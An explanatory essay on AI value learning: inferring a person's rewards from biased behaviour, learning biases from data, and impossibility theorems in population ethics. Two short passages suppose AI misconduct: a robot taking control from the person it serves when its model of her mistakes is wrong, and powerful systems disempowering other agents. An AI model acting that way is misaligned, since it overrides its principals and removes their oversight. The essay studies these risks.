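What people say about themselves is another source. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggests first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learning the rest from the lives they would lead. Rohin Shah, who wrote the essay, replies that this assumes people are reliable on that one subject. The reader answers that people are almost certainly mistaken about it too. Shah still thinks the assumption is better than most, and the result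 might be close enough. Similarly, in the research agenda discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people supply the assumptions and definitions, and the machine does most of the inferring.

A program that separates Dana's reward from her mistakes also has a reason to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If the assumptions used to separate reward from mistakes are wrong, the robot would take control to pursue a reward that isn't the person's own.

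### Learning people's mistakes from data

A program could try to learn people's biases instead of being given them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people moving around small grids, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each type also had a version that chose partly at random.

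The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and trained a neural network to imitate that planning. This assumption alone isn't enough, because someone could consistently minimise the opposite reward. So they also assumed either that the program knows the true rewards for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, the network starts as a copy of an optimal planner and then adjusts to the data.

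The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum and averaged over all twelve types of person. The last column shows how often each method predicted the perfect planner's actions after the walls in the grid moved.

| Method | Reward recovered | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume better actions are more likely | 79.7% | 59.8% |
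| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method with the fewest assumptions predicted actions best but learned almost nothing about the rewards. Anyone choosing between these methods by how well they predict behaviour would therefore have picked the one that was worst at learning the rewards.

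Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the network planned less well than an exact algorithm. When learning from a perfect planner, an exact algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support learning more than that conclusion suggests, since the exact algorithm averaged only 72% over all twelve types and recovered less than 10% from two of the noisy ones.

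In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards were known. The network recovered nearly all the reward in Shah and colleagues' test. In another test, a simulated robot arm only gestured towards where an object should go. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gesture made no progress.

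They also prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, even if the behaviour is far from optimal. But new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training data, and someone must label the rewards. Their main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. A simulator can provide those 12.8 million labels, but nobody has such labels for what people value. To help Dana this way, developers would need to know what many people like her really wanted, rather than what they chose, and the normative assumptions would then be hidden in the labels.

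A program that knows someone's bias can sometimes learn more from them than it would from a rational person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to flats. Suppose two landlords would almost certainly turn Dana down. If she judged her chances correctly, she would apply to neither, and the program wouldn't learn which flat she liked more. If she is too optimistic, she applies for her favourite. But a program with the wrong model of her optimism may misjudge how much she wants it. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, when actions can vary continuously, tiny errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

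More recent work still relies on assumptions of this kind. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate a task freely, then again after the researchers draw their attention to features they may have neglected. The method allows how reliably people act on each feature to differ between the two sets of demonstrations, but assumes the same reward for both, so it attributes any difference to attention rather than to a change in what people want. That seems reasonable for a short robot task, but would be riskier if the prompting itself changed what people want.

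### If there is no separate reward

All these replies assume that Dana has a reward function for the program to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may have values that they can't weigh against each other on one scale. Dana may have no view on how many minutes of commuting a garden is worth until someone asks, and her answer may depend on how they ask. In that case, no evidence could reveal the true pair of planner and reward, because there isn't one.

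Shah suggests a way round this in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*. If we can rank all possible courses of action, we can find a utility function that makes the best one optimal. Such a function always exists, even for someone whose actual choices are inconsistent. But another reader objects that calling a course of action "best" already relies on the judgement we wanted to explain with the utility function.

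If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is less of an obstacle, because there is no hidden fact for the program to miss. But in practice, a program that helps Dana must still decide when to follow her choices and when to question them, and it can't work that out from her behaviour alone.

### When no ranking satisfies every principle

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) starts from the opposite difficulty, that no value function fits. It draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that four plausible principles conflict.

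1. Raise their welfare to 91 and add 99,000 people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
2. Give all 100,000 people a welfare of 2. This is far more equal, and total welfare rises from 190,000 to 200,000, so the result is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.
4. Yet a population with excellent lives seems at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so the original 1,000 people are at least as good as the 100,000 at 3.

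The comparisons form a cycle, like Dana's cycle between three flats. A utility function can't produce a cycle, because it always ranks all outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed (a total order). Eckersley points out that learning the function from people doesn't avoid this problem. If people follow all four principles when they compare outcomes, their answers contain the cycle, and any utility function fitted to those answers must contradict at least one answer.

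A preference predictor could reproduce all four judgements, but for every outcome there would be another that people considered at least as good, so a program couldn't use the predictor to determine where to stop.

### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Eckersley's first proposal is a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two pairs in any cycle like this one must stay unranked. If the program ranks the pairs in steps 1 to 3, it follows that the 100,000 people at 3 are better than the original 1,000, so the program can't leave that pair unranked. It could instead leave the pairs in steps 2 and 4 unranked, for example, and rank the other two.

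This removes the contradiction, but the program no longer determines whether equality makes up for the loss to the best-off, or whether many poor lives can outweigh a few excellent ones, the questions that made the case hard. The partial order does not rank the original population against the 100,000 at 3, so it can't guide a program that has to choose between them. Eckersley suggests that the program could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a better option or treat the two as equal, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is also a choice if one of the outcomes will happen anyway.

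A partial order that leaves every pair unranked never contradicts any principle outright, but it also gives no guidance, much like the zero reward. So consistency alone can't show that a partial order is useful. A useful one also has to rank as much as people's values support.

Unranked pairs also cause problems when a program makes several choices in a row. Suppose Dana can't rank a quiet flat against a larger one, whether the quiet flat costs £900 or £950 a month. A program that swaps freely between unranked options could move her from the quiet flat at £900 to the larger one, then back to the quiet flat at £950, leaving her £50 a month worse off. It can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has given up, but the partial order doesn't supply that rule.

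The second proposal keeps total orders but gives the program probabilities for which of two outcomes is better. When the principles require a cycle of comparisons, every total order violates at least one comparison, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For the four comparisons above, the program can at best spread the risk evenly and be 75% confident in each.

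If the program then always moves to the outcome that is more likely to be better, it cycles forever, with 75% confidence at every step. Comparing all four outcomes at once doesn't help, since each has a 25% chance of being the best. Eckersley suggests either acting only when one option leads by a clear margin and otherwise asking a person, or choosing at random among options likely enough to be best. Random choice at least avoids always breaking the same principle. If the program instead gave each possible ranking a utility function and maximised the average, it would be using a single utility function again, and so would have to break one of the principles.

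Eckersley also hopes that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would disempower other agents only if those agents threatened a wide range of objectives. The theorems don't prove this conjecture.

A program could also learn from people which pairs of options to leave unranked. Eckersley notes that existing systems treat "I can't decide" as either no information or a sign that two options are about equal, when the person may be torn between them. Suppose Dana can't choose between a flat with a garden and one with a short commute. If she considers them equal, taking £10 off the rent of one should lead her to choose it. If she still can't choose, she is probably torn. But this test assumes that she would rather pay less, and a partial order doesn't justify that assumption any more than a utility function did. Someone who ranked options in the reverse of Dana's partial order, and always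 picked the one they ranked lower, would choose and hesitate exactly as she does.
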